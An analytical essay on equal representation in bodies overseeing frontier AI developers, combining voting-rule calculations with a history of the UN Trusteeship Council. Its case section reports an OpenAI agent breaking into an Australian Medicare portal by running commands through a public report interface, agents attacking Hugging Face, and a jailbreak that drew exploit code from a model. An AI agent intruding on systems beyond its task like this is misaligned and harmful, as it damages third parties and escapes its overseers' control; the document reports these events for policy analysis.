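# Equal representation of regulators and the regulated in bodies that oversee frontier AI developers

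## Who supervises, who is supervised and who is governed

A supervisory body has equal representation, or parity, when the members who examine others and the members under examination hold the same number of seats or the same total of votes. The classic case is the United Nations Trusteeship Council, which divided its seats equally between states that administered trust territories and states that did not. Bodies in other fields, including labour law and protection of the ozone layer, balance opposing sides in different ways.

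In 2026 the question of who gets a seat on oversight bodies arose for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for mandatory testing of such models before release and evaluation by independent experts. They also called on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Twenty-two leaders signed the call. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* noted that the United States and China, home to most of the developers, did not sign. If such an institution is created, someone will have to decide how to divide the seats between the states that have the developers and all other states. An even split is appealing because neither side could outvote the other, but it is much less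 clear whether it would benefit the people who live with the results.

### The four positions

Any arrangement for supervising a frontier AI developer has four positions. The overseeing body examines conduct and issues findings or decisions. The host state is where the developer is based, and its law can bind the developer directly. The developer builds and runs the models. The governed are the people affected by what the developer does, whether or not they are represented anywhere. One actor can fill more than one position, and some arrangements leave a position empty.

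A body made up of states has no direct authority over companies, because the agreement that creates it binds only the states that join. To make the body's decisions binding on a company, the host state has to turn them into a law, a licence condition or an order. If the host state never joined, or joins and does nothing, the decisions do not bind the company. Biometric Update describes a similar division of labour now taking shape, in which the UN offers a place to coordinate, standards organisations write technical requirements, and national governments write and enforce the obligations. The article leaves open whether a future UN convention would give an international body its own enforcement powers.

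Other states have some leverage because they can set conditions for selling a model in their own markets, and the European Union's AI Act already places binding duties on developers. But market rules work best on products, and the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 happened during testing, before the systems reached any customer. The host state is best placed to act on a model that is still inside the laboratory.

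On a council with equal numbers of host states and other states, the developer would have no seat. Its views would reach the council only through its host government, if at all, and the two may be on bad terms. People outside the host states would depend on their own governments, which might not have seats. People inside a host state would be represented only by a government on the side under examination. For example, an American who wants stricter rules for American laboratories would have to rely on the United States delegation to ask for them.

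*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites one poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, and another in which 63% favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction while safeguards are put in place. It argues that a handful of executives and officials have substituted their own preference for speed for the public's preference. The article is an opinion piece, and poll results on an unfamiliar subject depend on how the question is worded. Still, if the argument is even roughly right, a seat for the host state would not represent the view of most people who live there.

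Countries without a major AI company have a different complaint. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, has gathered signatures from 58 legislators in 36 countries for a declaration in favour of negotiating a UN convention. According to Biometric Update, they argue that such countries are putting AI into government services and critical infrastructure with no say over how anyone builds or releases it.

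### An agent in the Medicare portal

Australia experienced being governed in this sense in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on computers by itself) broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament.

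OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal system without the safeguards usual in the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States). Although it had no account or password, it got the server to run its commands by submitting them through the interface that the public uses for reports. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back.

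The OpenAI agent that hacked a Medicare web portal did little damage. OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI's review had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", and a later government review found that the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data.

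OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in internally by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity that the company began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, only on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters he was deeply disappointed and that his government had conveyed its "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

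The Australian side was slow too. Staff at Services Australia found the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office did not hear of it until nine days after the email arrived. No one in government had noticed the intrusion when it happened, so even with a seat on a well-designed council, Australia could have had nothing to raise there that summer.

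No body oversaw dealings between OpenAI and Australia, and no rule required the company to report incidents such as the intrusion by its agent. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* explained that the decision to disclose was entirely the company's. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic have since told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report.

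In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced plans for its own dedicated AI regulator. The regulator would evaluate models independently and be able to impose "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system. The legislation is due in 2027.

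None of this applies to what OpenAI did in June. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the agent had broken no current law and that nobody expected OpenAI to face consequences. It also reported that the federal police had not opened an investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime. The lack of a formal report explains why the police did not investigate, but it does not show whether any law was broken.

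### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the same month the United States showed how quickly a host state can restrict a developer. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, on 12 June, the government directed the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both.

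The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department issued it under export control law, and National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called it the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) stated that the order did not require a shutdown. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

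The government's concern was a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It complied but said it disagreed. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. These claims deserve less weight because Anthropic was assessing its own product.

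The controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had already restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations after an approval on 26 June. In the meantime, the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. By Anthropic's own figures, it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The company promised the government expanded early access to future models whose new capabilities bear on national security, along with staff and computing power for joint testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced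 AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

Here the host state was also the overseeing body. It acted within three days of the release without setting out its grounds in its letter, and the foreign governments whose citizens lost access had no vote. It was also hardly neutral. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) recounts that earlier in the year the Trump administration had named Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company insisted on safeguards for military uses of its models, and that Anthropic had sued. That lawsuit gives reason to question the assumption that the United States would speak for its developers in an international council.

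### Representation, parity, influence and accountability

Arguments about who should sit on a supervisory body tend to conflate several different goods. One is representation, which means having a seat. Developing countries are well represented in some of the bodies that matter for AI. At the June 2026 plenary of the study group that writes security standards for the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from World Bank client countries. Yet Biometric Update points out that a standard cannot determine who must apply it, who inspects compliance or what penalty follows a failure. Those delegations therefore have a large say over standards that developers don't have to follow unless a government makes them mandatory.

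Parity gives two sides the same number of seats, so someone must first sort the members into sides. This is harder than it looks for AI. Australia has no leading AI company and was the injured party in the Medicare case, but it also wants to stay on working terms with the laboratories. Marles said that Australia had to engage with them to shape the technology. A body divided into two sides would seat Australia with the supervisors, but it might not reliably vote with them.

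The June suspension shows that influence depends only loosely on holding a seat. Amazon had no formal place in the government's decision, but a report by its researchers started the affair. Anthropic had no formal place either, yet it negotiated its way from a ban to an approval in under three weeks. Outsiders cannot tell how much the new classifier contributed to that result and how much the promises of early access did. The users, who had the most to gain from a quick settlement, took no part in the talks.

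Accountability means having to explain one's conduct and face consequences for it. OpenAI explained itself to Australia late, at a time it chose, and has faced no penalty. Supervisors can also lack this obligation. Anthropic did not deny that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it asked for a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June offered no such process.

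Equal seats guarantee parity, but they represent only the two groups the founders had in mind. Influence and accountability depend on other arrangements or on how members vote. Assessing a body built this way therefore means asking whom the equality protects and which decisions it keeps the body from making.

The two cases of June 2026 suggest that deadlock on an evenly split council could either prevent harm or allow it. If the directive against Fable 5 had needed approval from a council split evenly between host states and the rest, and the two halves had disagreed, the model would have stayed online. That would have spared customers 18 days without service if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, but left a dangerous tool in public hands if the Commerce Department was right. If the same council deadlocked over a rule on incident reporting, disclosure would remain at the company's discretion.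 The next government whose files an agent enters might again learn of it twelve weeks later, through an inbox meant for tips from the public.

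## How equal representation changes a vote

If a council has six states that host frontier AI developers and six that do not, and each half votes as a bloc, every contested motion ends in a tie. Supporters of equal seats say this protects each side, while critics say it leaves the council unable to act. Who is right depends on how the council counts votes and what happens when it fails to decide.

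### Voting rules and the default outcome

Under a simple majority, a motion passes when more members vote for it than against it, and a tie counts as a defeat. If all twelve members vote, a motion needs seven votes to pass, so each side of six needs at least one vote from the other.

A charter can add a thirteenth member who belongs to neither group. The threshold stays at seven, but a united half now needs only the neutral member's vote to reach it, and there are no ties as long as everyone votes. The neutral member therefore decides whenever the two halves oppose each other, which gives both halves reason to compete for the power to appoint that person.

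A concurrent majority rule requires a majority within each group. With six members a side, at least four on each side have to agree. A group of three can block a decision as effectively as a group of a hundred, so two sides can have equal blocking power without equal seats.

A body decides by consensus when no member objects, so one member can block a decision by objecting. A reluctant government can let a decision through by staying silent, which is often easier than voting yes. The calculation below treats consensus as a unanimous yes vote.

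The default outcome is what happens if the body fails to decide. Tsebelis (2002) mostly calls this the "status quo" in *Veto Players*, a standard work of political science on who can block change, but concedes in a note that "default outcome" would be more exact. In parliaments, the default is usually the status quo. In data that Tsebelis cites on 541 bills in eighteen Western European countries, the final vote was between the bill and the status quo 73% of the time. The founders of a new body can choose a different default.

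### A vote to hold back a model

Suppose the council votes on a motion to hold back a new model until further tests are complete. All six supervising members vote yes. Each of the six supervised members votes yes with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and otherwise votes no. The 0.1 is an illustration, not an estimate from any real body.

Under a simple majority rule, the motion passes if at least one of the six supervised members defects. The chance that none of them defects is 0.9⁶, or about 0.531, so the motion passes with probability 1 − 0.531, or about 47%.

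With an additional neutral member who votes yes half the time, the motion fails only if all six supervised members and the neutral member vote no. The probability of that is 0.531 × 0.5 = 0.266, so the motion passes about 73% of the time.

With concurrent majorities, at least four of the six supervised members have to defect. There are 15 ways to pick four defectors out of six, 6 ways to pick five and one way to pick all six, which gives

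15 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9² + 6 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9 + 0.1⁶ = 0.00127,

or about 0.13%. Consensus needs all six, and the probability of that is 0.1⁶, one in a million.

### A vote to release it

If the motion is reversed, so that the model stays in the laboratory unless the council approves its release, a deadlock prevents release instead of allowing it as in the first version. The members hold the same views as before, so the six supervising members vote no and each supervised member votes yes with probability 0.9. Under a simple majority, release needs seven votes and can get at most six, so it always fails. It also always fails under concurrent majorities and consensus.

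With a neutral member, the direction of the motion makes no difference, because the default matters only when neither side can win. The model is released only if all six supervised members hold firm and the neutral member votes yes. The probability of that is again 0.266, so the model stays in the laboratory 73% of the time.

| Rule | Chance that the model stays in, if the motion is to hold it back | Chance that the model stays in, if the motion is to release it |
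|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, six against six | 47% | 100% |
| The same with a neutral thirteenth member | 73% | 73% |
| Concurrent majorities, four of six on each side | 0.13% | 100% |
| Consensus | 0.0001% | 100% |

In this example, the default can matter more than the voting rule. Under concurrent majorities, the same twelve members with the same opinions either almost never hold the model back or always hold it back, depending on who has to bring the motion. Requiring approval also has a drawback, since a deadlock would hold back a harmless model as well as a dangerous one.

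### Blocs that coordinate

The weak assumption here is that members vote independently. Governments on the same side of a council talk and trade favours before a vote, and they often face the same pressures at home. Suppose the six supervised members agree on a position beforehand, and that position is yes one time in ten. Each member still votes yes with probability 0.1, but all six now always vote the same way.

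If each side votes with perfect discipline, the motion to hold the model back passes only 10% of the time by simple majority, down from 47%. Its chances under concurrent majorities and consensus rise to 10%, because a bloc that gives way at all gives way as a whole. Without a neutral member, the three rules are therefore equivalent, and each side has a veto under all of them. With a neutral member, the motion passes with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

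The voting rule may also affect how disciplined the blocs are. Under a simple majority, one defector changes the result, so the other five supervised members have a strong reason to press a wavering member to stay in line. A lone defector changes nothing under concurrent majorities, so a government can vote yes to please its public without affecting the result. Members would therefore probably be less likely to break ranks under a simple majority. If the probability were 0.02 instead of 0.1, the motion would pass about 11% of the time, even with independent votes.

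Assuming that all six supervising members vote yes also overstates the motion's chances. If each of them, too, has a 0.1 probability of voting against their own side, the motion passes only when more supervised members than supervising members do so. That happens 29% of the time, and 42% of votes end in a tie.

### What agreement costs

Requiring more members to agree protects the minority but makes decisions harder to reach. Buchanan and Tullock (1962) modeled this trade-off in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They asked what share of a group a rational person would want to have to agree before a decision could pass, if that person didn't yet know which decisions would come up.

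The person faces two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses that other people's choices impose. They fall as more members have to agree, and they reach zero at unanimity because nobody willingly consents to a loss. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they climb steeply near unanimity. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two. Half plus one has no special status in the model. A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, treats decision costs as the only rational economic reason to accept anything less than unanimity.

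Decision costs climb so steeply because members can hold out. When a proposal needs only some of the members and one of them asks too much, its backers can turn to someone else. When it needs everyone, each member can demand most of the gain in return for consent. An evenly split council can resemble either case. If the supervised members act separately, the supervising side needs only one of their six votes and can seek it from any of them. If they act as a bloc, both sides must agree before anything passes, even though the written threshold is still seven of twelve.

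Buchanan and Tullock assume that people cannot predict which side of later votes they will be on. They concede that their model has little relevance where a sharp division makes permanent coalitions predictable and one of them starts with a clear advantage. A council charter that sorts members into host states and other states creates such a division. Buchanan and Tullock add that their analysis still applies if there is some movement between groups. A state can become a host by acquiring a frontier developer, but few look likely to do so soon.

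Tsebelis's theory fits permanent sides better. He defines a veto player as an actor who must agree before the status quo can change. His earlier article, *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), counts a group that decides by majority rule as a single veto player. Concurrent majorities therefore create two veto players on the council, and consensus creates twelve. A simple majority formally creates none, but it creates two when each bloc votes together. Change becomes harder when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart, and when each is more united internally.

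The distance between the current rule and each group's ideal matters a good deal, as a review of the book from the Independent Institute points out. Suppose the strictness of testing rules runs from 0 to 10. The supervising group's ideal is 8, the supervised group's is 3, and each prefers rules closer to its ideal. If the current rule is 2, both groups gain from any rule between 2 and 4, so some tightening can pass. The group that writes the proposal can get a rule closer to its ideal. The supervising group would propose something just under 4, and the supervised group would propose 3.

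Equal blocking power prevents change only when the current rule lies between what the two sides want. If the current rule is 5, one group wants to raise it and the other wants to lower it, so nothing passes. An alarming incident could end the deadlock by moving the supervised group's ideal from 3 to 6. Both groups would then prefer any rule between 5 and 7 to the current one.

Tsebelis treats this stability as neither good nor bad in itself. He argues that having several veto players keeps budget deficits high in a country accustomed to high deficits, such as Italy, and low in one accustomed to low deficits, such as Switzerland.

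### The argument for protection

The argument that equal seats protect the governed has four premises:

1. One of the two groups shares the interests of the governed.
2. Without equal seats, the other members would outvote that group.
3. The power to block decisions is enough to protect the governed.
4. The body's decisions affect what the supervised party does.

John C. Calhoun, a nineteenth-century politician from South Carolina, gave the classic defence of this kind of protection. In *Union and Liberty*, a collection of his political writings, he distinguished two ways of finding out what a community wants. One is to count votes across the whole community, which gives a numerical majority. The other is to ask each major interest separately, "through its own majority", and require all of them to consent, which he called a concurrent majority.

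Calhoun thought that elections alone would transfer control from officials to the majority, which would be just as inclined to abuse it. Written limits on power would not help, because the majority would also control how they were interpreted. He concluded that each interest needed a veto, which he called a "negative". By the same reasoning, a clause requiring an AI council to consider countries without AI companies would give those countries little protection, and holding half of the votes would give them much more.

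Calhoun's own cause is a good reason to doubt that a group's veto will protect everyone in the group. As Infoplease's *Calhoun, John Caldwell* explains, the minority he had in mind was the South, and his ideas are tied to slavery. Enslaved people had no voice in the Southern majority that would have used the veto. His theory ignored this problem because it assumed that everyone within an interest had the same stake in what the government did, and could therefore trust that interest's majority. On an AI council, a government that wanted cheap AI services for its ministries might similarly vote with the host states while its citizens bore the risks.

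Without equal seats, the supervising group would probably be outvoted in a small club of AI powers. In an assembly with one vote per state, the host states would be outvoted instead, because very few countries have a frontier developer. Equal seats would then protect the supervised side. The economist Anthony Downs, quoted at length by Leoni in *Leoni on Voting and the Market*, defended simple majority rule on the ground that every voter should have equal weight. But if two host states hold half of the votes and ten other states share the rest, each host state's vote weighs five times as much as any other state's.

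The premise about blocking is the weakest of the four. Calhoun feared what a government would do, and a veto is a sensible defence against that. The people affected by frontier AI also have to worry about what a company will do if nobody stops it. Buchanan and Tullock point out in *The Rule of Unanimity* that failing to act jointly, when joint action would bring benefits, leaves a cost in place. A veto on a council protects the governed from a developer only where the developer needs the council's permission, so it would not have helped Australia while an OpenAI agent was inside the Medicare portal.

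Even when the council reaches a decision, a veto over its decisions protects nobody if the host state declines to enforce them. A finding without legal force can still embarrass a government or give other countries grounds to restrict a product. A defender of equal seats could cite this, but it is a reason to want the body to issue findings, which a veto makes rarer.

### The argument that equal seats stall decisions

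The opposing argument also needs four premises:

1. Members vote in blocs.
2. Nothing breaks a tie.
3. Failure to decide leaves a harm in place.
4. A body without parity would reach a decision, and the supervised party would obey it.

Members may not vote with the side the charter assigns them to. The United States and China are rivals, and either might vote to restrict the other's laboratories. One such vote is enough to break a six-to-six tie. Calhoun would have expected blocs to form anyway, since he thought that competition for control of a government divides even a community without conflicting interests into two hostile parties. The theory does not establish how often an evenly split body deadlocks, so the recorded tie votes of the UN Trusteeship Council are useful evidence.

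A charter can keep equal seats and still break ties by giving the chair a casting vote, adding a neutral member or sending tied questions to a court. But governments that insist on parity because they distrust each other may also struggle to agree on a neutral person, and they would be giving that person considerable power. In the example above, adding a neutral member to two disciplined blocs raised the motion's chances from 10% to 55%.

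A deadlock lets harmful conduct continue only if the default is to permit it, and a body's founders can choose the default. At the International Seabed Authority, for instance, a recommended mining plan counts as approved if the council fails to decide in time. An AI council could instead treat a missed deadline as a refusal.

The default also determines who has to compromise. Calhoun thought that mutual vetoes would force the parties to agree, because the alternative was anarchy, "the greatest of all evils". Vetoes have that effect only if failing to agree hurts both sides. When a developer may carry on by default, the host states can wait, and only the supervising side has a reason to concede. When the model stays in the laboratory by default, the pressure falls on the host states instead. A default between the two would put some pressure on both. For example, if the council were divided,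 the model could remain available to a small group of vetted users, so the developer would lose most of its market and the other side would not get a complete halt.

The last premise compares an evenly split body with one that reaches decisions and has them followed. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule quotes the Victorian jurist James Fitzjames Stephen on why losers accept a vote. Stephen described parliamentary government as a mild form of compulsion in which people agree to test their strength by "counting heads instead of breaking heads". The minority gives way because the count shows its members that they are outnumbered, whether or not they think they are wrong.

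A vote of ten small states against the United States would not show that the ten were stronger. The United States could ignore the result or leave the council, and the developer could release its model anyway. A council with equal representation would pass fewer measures, but at least one host state would have voted for each. It could change more of what developers do, provided the governments that voted for a measure also enforced it at home.

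## Equal seats in practice: the UN Trusteeship Council

The Trusteeship Council supervised eleven territories in Africa and the Pacific, most of them former German colonies. A state such as Britain or Belgium governed each territory under an agreement with the United Nations and reported to the Council every year. These administering states were the supervised parties, and only they could change how the territories were governed. The Council could only make recommendations. Its members were governments, whereas its predecessor at the League of Nations was a commission of experts.

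### Seats and votes

Article 86 of the United Nations Charter gave a seat on the Trusteeship Council to every state that administered a trust territory and to each permanent member of the Security Council (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) that did not. The General Assembly then elected enough other states, for three-year terms, to make the numbers of administering and non-administering members equal. Under Article 89, each member had one vote, and decisions needed a majority of the members present and voting.

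The Trusteeship Council had six administering and six non-administering members in 1955, and seven of each once Italy took a full seat. The United Nations' *Article 86*, part of its published review of its own practice, lists the administering members in the late 1950s as Australia, Belgium, France, Italy, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other seven were China, the Soviet Union and five elected states, initially Burma, Guatemala, Haiti, India and Syria.

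The inhabitants of the territories had no seat on the Council. In 1954 the Assembly passed a resolution on their taking part in the Council's work. The Council took note of it but adopted no procedure to carry it out. Some inhabitants did attend, but as members of an administering state's delegation, chosen by that state. New Zealand brought three Western Samoans to one session, for example, and Italy brought Somalia's minister of economic affairs to another. In 1959 the Nauru Local Government Council asked for a representative to join the Australian delegation whenever a report on Nauru came up. Australia replied that it had no objection in principle and would bear the idea in mind.

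Which side the equal split protected depends on the alternative. Without the elected members, seven administering states would have faced only China and the Soviet Union, so the elected seats protected the supervising side. A Soviet delegate quoted in *The Composition of the Trusteeship Council* (1969) described parity this way in 1967, saying it was meant to stop the administering powers from outnumbering the others. Compared with supervision by the General Assembly alone, however, parity protected the same seven states from being outvoted, because they would have been a small minority there. The Assembly was the more realistic alternative, because it already had authority over most of the same territories.

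### Reports, petitions and visits

The Council's yearly examination of a territory started from a questionnaire on the political, economic, social and educational advancement of its inhabitants. The Council wrote the questions and could change them as it saw fit. The United Nations' *Rules of Procedure of the Trusteeship Council* (1952) gave the administering state six months after the end of the year to submit a report based on the questionnaire.

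The administering state also sent a special representative, who made an opening statement and then took questions, usually over several meetings. After a general debate, a committee drafted conclusions and recommendations. The Council voted on the draft and put the result in its annual report to the General Assembly. The special representative had no vote and could not join the discussion of specific conclusions, but his government had its own seat and could vote on the findings about itself.

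Anyone could petition the Council, whether or not they lived in a trust territory, but it normally refused to hear complaints about the judgments of competent courts. A committee of three administering and three other members examined each petition first. The administering state sent written observations, within two months where possible. The committee then drafted a resolution for the Council to vote on, and the Secretary-General told the petitioner the result. According to the United Nations' *Article 87*, the draft usually began by referring the petitioner to the administering state's observations, and the committee added any recommendations it thought necessary. A petitioner who complained about the administering state might therefore receive little more than a reference to that state's reply.

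The Council disposed of 956 petitions by this procedure at its four regular sessions in 1955 and 1956, but it still fell behind. The worst backlog came from the French-administered Cameroons, where a visiting mission declined to accept messages sent through several political organizations that France had dissolved. Those messages later reached UN headquarters along with others that the mission had been unable to read individually, about 35,000 in all. A committee of Australia and India sorted through them and found just over 600 that contained specific personal complaints. The Council sent 506 of these on for examination as petitions and dismissed the rest as inconsequential. It treated most of the messages without such complaints as comments on general conditions, to be considered when it next examined the territory.

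A petitioner could also ask to speak in person. The Council received fourteen such requests during those four sessions and granted six. It told three petitioners from the French Cameroons to take their grievances to the next visiting mission. Another request failed on a 6 to 6 vote. Three requests came from the organizations that France had dissolved, and the Council refused them by 7 to 5, with 2 abstentions, because the organizations were now illegal.

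The published total does not name the voters, but it fits all seven administering states voting no and two of the other seven abstaining. Abstentions did not count as votes, so a united half could win outright whenever the other half was divided. If they did vote this way, the supervised states won without needing a tie, after one of them had banned the organizations that wanted to complain about it.

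Visits gave the Council information that did not come through the administering state. Each year a mission went to East Africa, West Africa or the Pacific. Two administering states and two other states each nominated one member, and the four members answered only to the Council. The 1956 mission to the Pacific lasted 105 days.

The Charter allowed visits only "at times agreed upon with the administering authority". In 1954 the General Assembly asked for a special mission to study whether British and French Togoland should unite. France refused, arguing that the Charter permitted only regular visits. The Council gave the task to a regular mission already due in 1955, and the compromise passed by 11 votes to none, with one abstention. The study went ahead only after France had agreed to its form.

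### Forty-nine double ties

If a vote was tied, Rule 38 required a second one, either at the next meeting or after a short recess. If the second vote produced no majority in favour, the proposal was lost. Nobody had a casting vote. For elections to a single post, however, the rules provided for breaking a tie by drawing lots.

The United Nations' *Article 89* counted 49 proposals that failed after two successive ties at the four sessions of 1955 and 1956: 15 at the fifteenth session, 17 at the sixteenth, 7 at the seventeenth and 10 at the eighteenth. A pause and a second vote broke the tie on only 3 of the 52 proposals that tied at first, with two passing and one failing. This suggests that members had usually made up their minds, or had instructions from their governments, before the first vote.

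Most of the 49 proposals were parts of draft resolutions on petitions or recommendations about conditions in the territories. Eight were about whether to examine particular documents as petitions, seven were about requests from the General Assembly, and three were about oral hearings. The others were about a French draft on the future of Togoland.

The review does not give the total number of proposals that the Council voted on, so the figure of 49 does not show how often the Council deadlocked. The review also covers only two years, so it does not show whether ties were as frequent earlier or later. It does not list how each member voted, so a tie might mean that two united groups opposed each other, or that some members of each group voted with the other.

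The two sides did not always vote as blocs. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union repeatedly asked for a separate vote on who should represent China, and usually lost 10 to 4. Each side had seven members, so at least three of the ten opposing votes must have come from states that administered no territory.

Most of the proposals that failed were parts of, or alternatives to, proposals that the Council adopted. A tie therefore usually meant a weaker or different text rather than none. How much this mattered depends on what the lost passages said, because a resolution could pass after losing the one sentence that would have asked an administering state to act.

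At its sixteenth session, the Trusteeship Council failed to decide a petition because its votes tied. The petitions committee had offered two alternative drafts, and the Council tied twice on each. With no other draft to vote on, it sent the petition back to the committee. The Council adopted a resolution on the petition at its next session, which opened more than six months later.

The eighteenth session produced a more serious failure. The Council considered three alternative conclusions on how one territory should attain self-government or independence, and adopted none, because of tied votes or for other reasons. The sponsor of one then proposed sending all three to the General Assembly. Others were willing to report the failure but did not want to include proposals that the Council had not adopted. The Council voted 7 to 6, with 1 abstention, to include them.

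The Assembly could therefore see what the Council had failed to agree on. Any member could also attach a statement of minority views to a report, and each chapter on a territory summarized what individual members had said. A proposal that lost on a tie could still reach the Assembly, where the administering states had far less voting power.

### The 1954 mission to Tanganyika

In 1954 a mission visited British-administered Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, and the other East African territories. Hansard (1955), the record of British parliamentary debates, lists its members as Reid of New Zealand, the chairman; Sears of the United States; Eguizabal of El Salvador; and Jaipal of India. New Zealand and the United States were administering states, while El Salvador and India were not.

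The mission recommended a timetable for Tanganyika's political advance, leading to self-government within a set period. The trusteeship agreement for Somaliland, under Italian administration, already provided for independence after ten years. The mission also called for elections as an early step in constitutional reform and for training Africans for higher posts in the civil service.

Reid dissented from all the major recommendations. The mission could have split evenly if Sears had joined him, but Sears sided with the members from El Salvador and India. The UN published the mission's report in New York in January 1955.

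Alan Lennox-Boyd, Britain's colonial secretary, told the House of Commons in March that his government regarded a timetable as "wholly unacceptable". He complained that the report gave too much emphasis to one party, the Tanganyika African National Union, and too little to chiefs and elected councils. He accepted that the UN was entitled to inquire and that Britain had a duty to help, but said it was for the British government alone to decide which recommendations to carry out.

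Sears had endorsed the timetable in a personal capacity. In *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for International Organization Affairs (Key)*, Key explained that Britain and Belgium protested strongly to the State Department, which then instructed Sears to tell the Council that his government thought a timetable unrealistic for the time being. He did so on 25 February, but added that his own views were somewhat different. Key described American policy on such questions as a compromise between the State, Defense and Interior departments. The United States administered Pacific islands of its own, and a few weeks later Sears told an Interior official that it was ridiculous to fear that other members would demand timetables for them.

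Before it decided, the Council heard from people in Tanganyika, including Sir Charles Phillips, chairman of the Tanganyika Unofficial Members' Organisation, according to the United Nations' *Trusteeship Council Official Records*. On 25 March 1955 the Council adopted a resolution on the mission's reports. As Lennox-Boyd told the Commons in May, it did not endorse the main political recommendations, in particular the timetable (Hansard (1955)).

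A year later the American position had changed. Sears wrote in *Letter From the Representative at the Trusteeship Council (Sears)* that his delegation had asked Britain and Belgium to consider setting intermediate targets and dates in politics, the economy, social policy and education. He suggested, for example, adding perhaps three or more Africans to Tanganyika's Legislative Council after three years. He called the idea "nothing startling", but the British representative opposed it almost angrily. On 2 April 1956 the Council approved reports that recommended intermediate target dates for Tanganyika and for Ruanda-Urundi, the Belgian territory.

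Because the two sides had equal numbers, one American defection could produce a majority if the other side stayed together. The American government prevented its representative from defecting in 1955, then encouraged him to do so in 1956 for a much milder proposal. The episode therefore supports both sides of the argument about equal seats. Parity delayed the recommendation by about a year and weakened it from a timetable for self-government to a request to consider partial targets. However, the milder version had the support of the United States, a major administering power and one of Britain's closest allies, so London could not blame it entirely on anti-colonial states. Britain still opposed it, and the Charter did not require Britain to carry it out.

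### Pressure from the General Assembly

Article 87 placed the Council under the General Assembly's authority, except in strategic areas, where the Security Council was responsible. Every UN member had a vote in the Assembly, so seven administering states could not block a resolution there by themselves, but in the Council they could block a proposal to act on it. The seven double ties on Assembly requests show this happening, although the review does not give individual members' votes.

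Delegates disagreed about how much authority the Assembly had over the Council. According to the United Nations record, one speaker in the Assembly's Fourth Committee, which dealt with trusteeship, accepted that the Council was under the Assembly but argued that Article 89 made it an independent deliberative body. If the Council had merely carried out the Assembly's wishes, the equal division of seats would have been almost worthless to the administering states.

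The February 1951 debate on corporal punishment shows how little the Council could do with an Assembly resolution. The Assembly had called for abolition in all trust territories. In the United Nations' *Trusteeship Council Official Records* (1951), the Soviet delegate recalled that a visiting mission had found corporal punishment still used in Ruanda-Urundi, and that the Council had already recommended an end to whipping there. Iraq's delegate wanted more information from the administering states for the next session, and the Soviet delegate wanted them to report what they had done about the resolution.

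Sir Alan Burns, for the United Kingdom, said he would oppose anything beyond taking note of the resolution. The French delegate pointed out that if such recommendations were binding, they would bind only the six states that administered territories. The Soviet delegate answered that the Charter's principles already obliged those states to abolish corporal punishment. Nobody put a formal proposal for a report to the vote, and the Council took note of the resolution.

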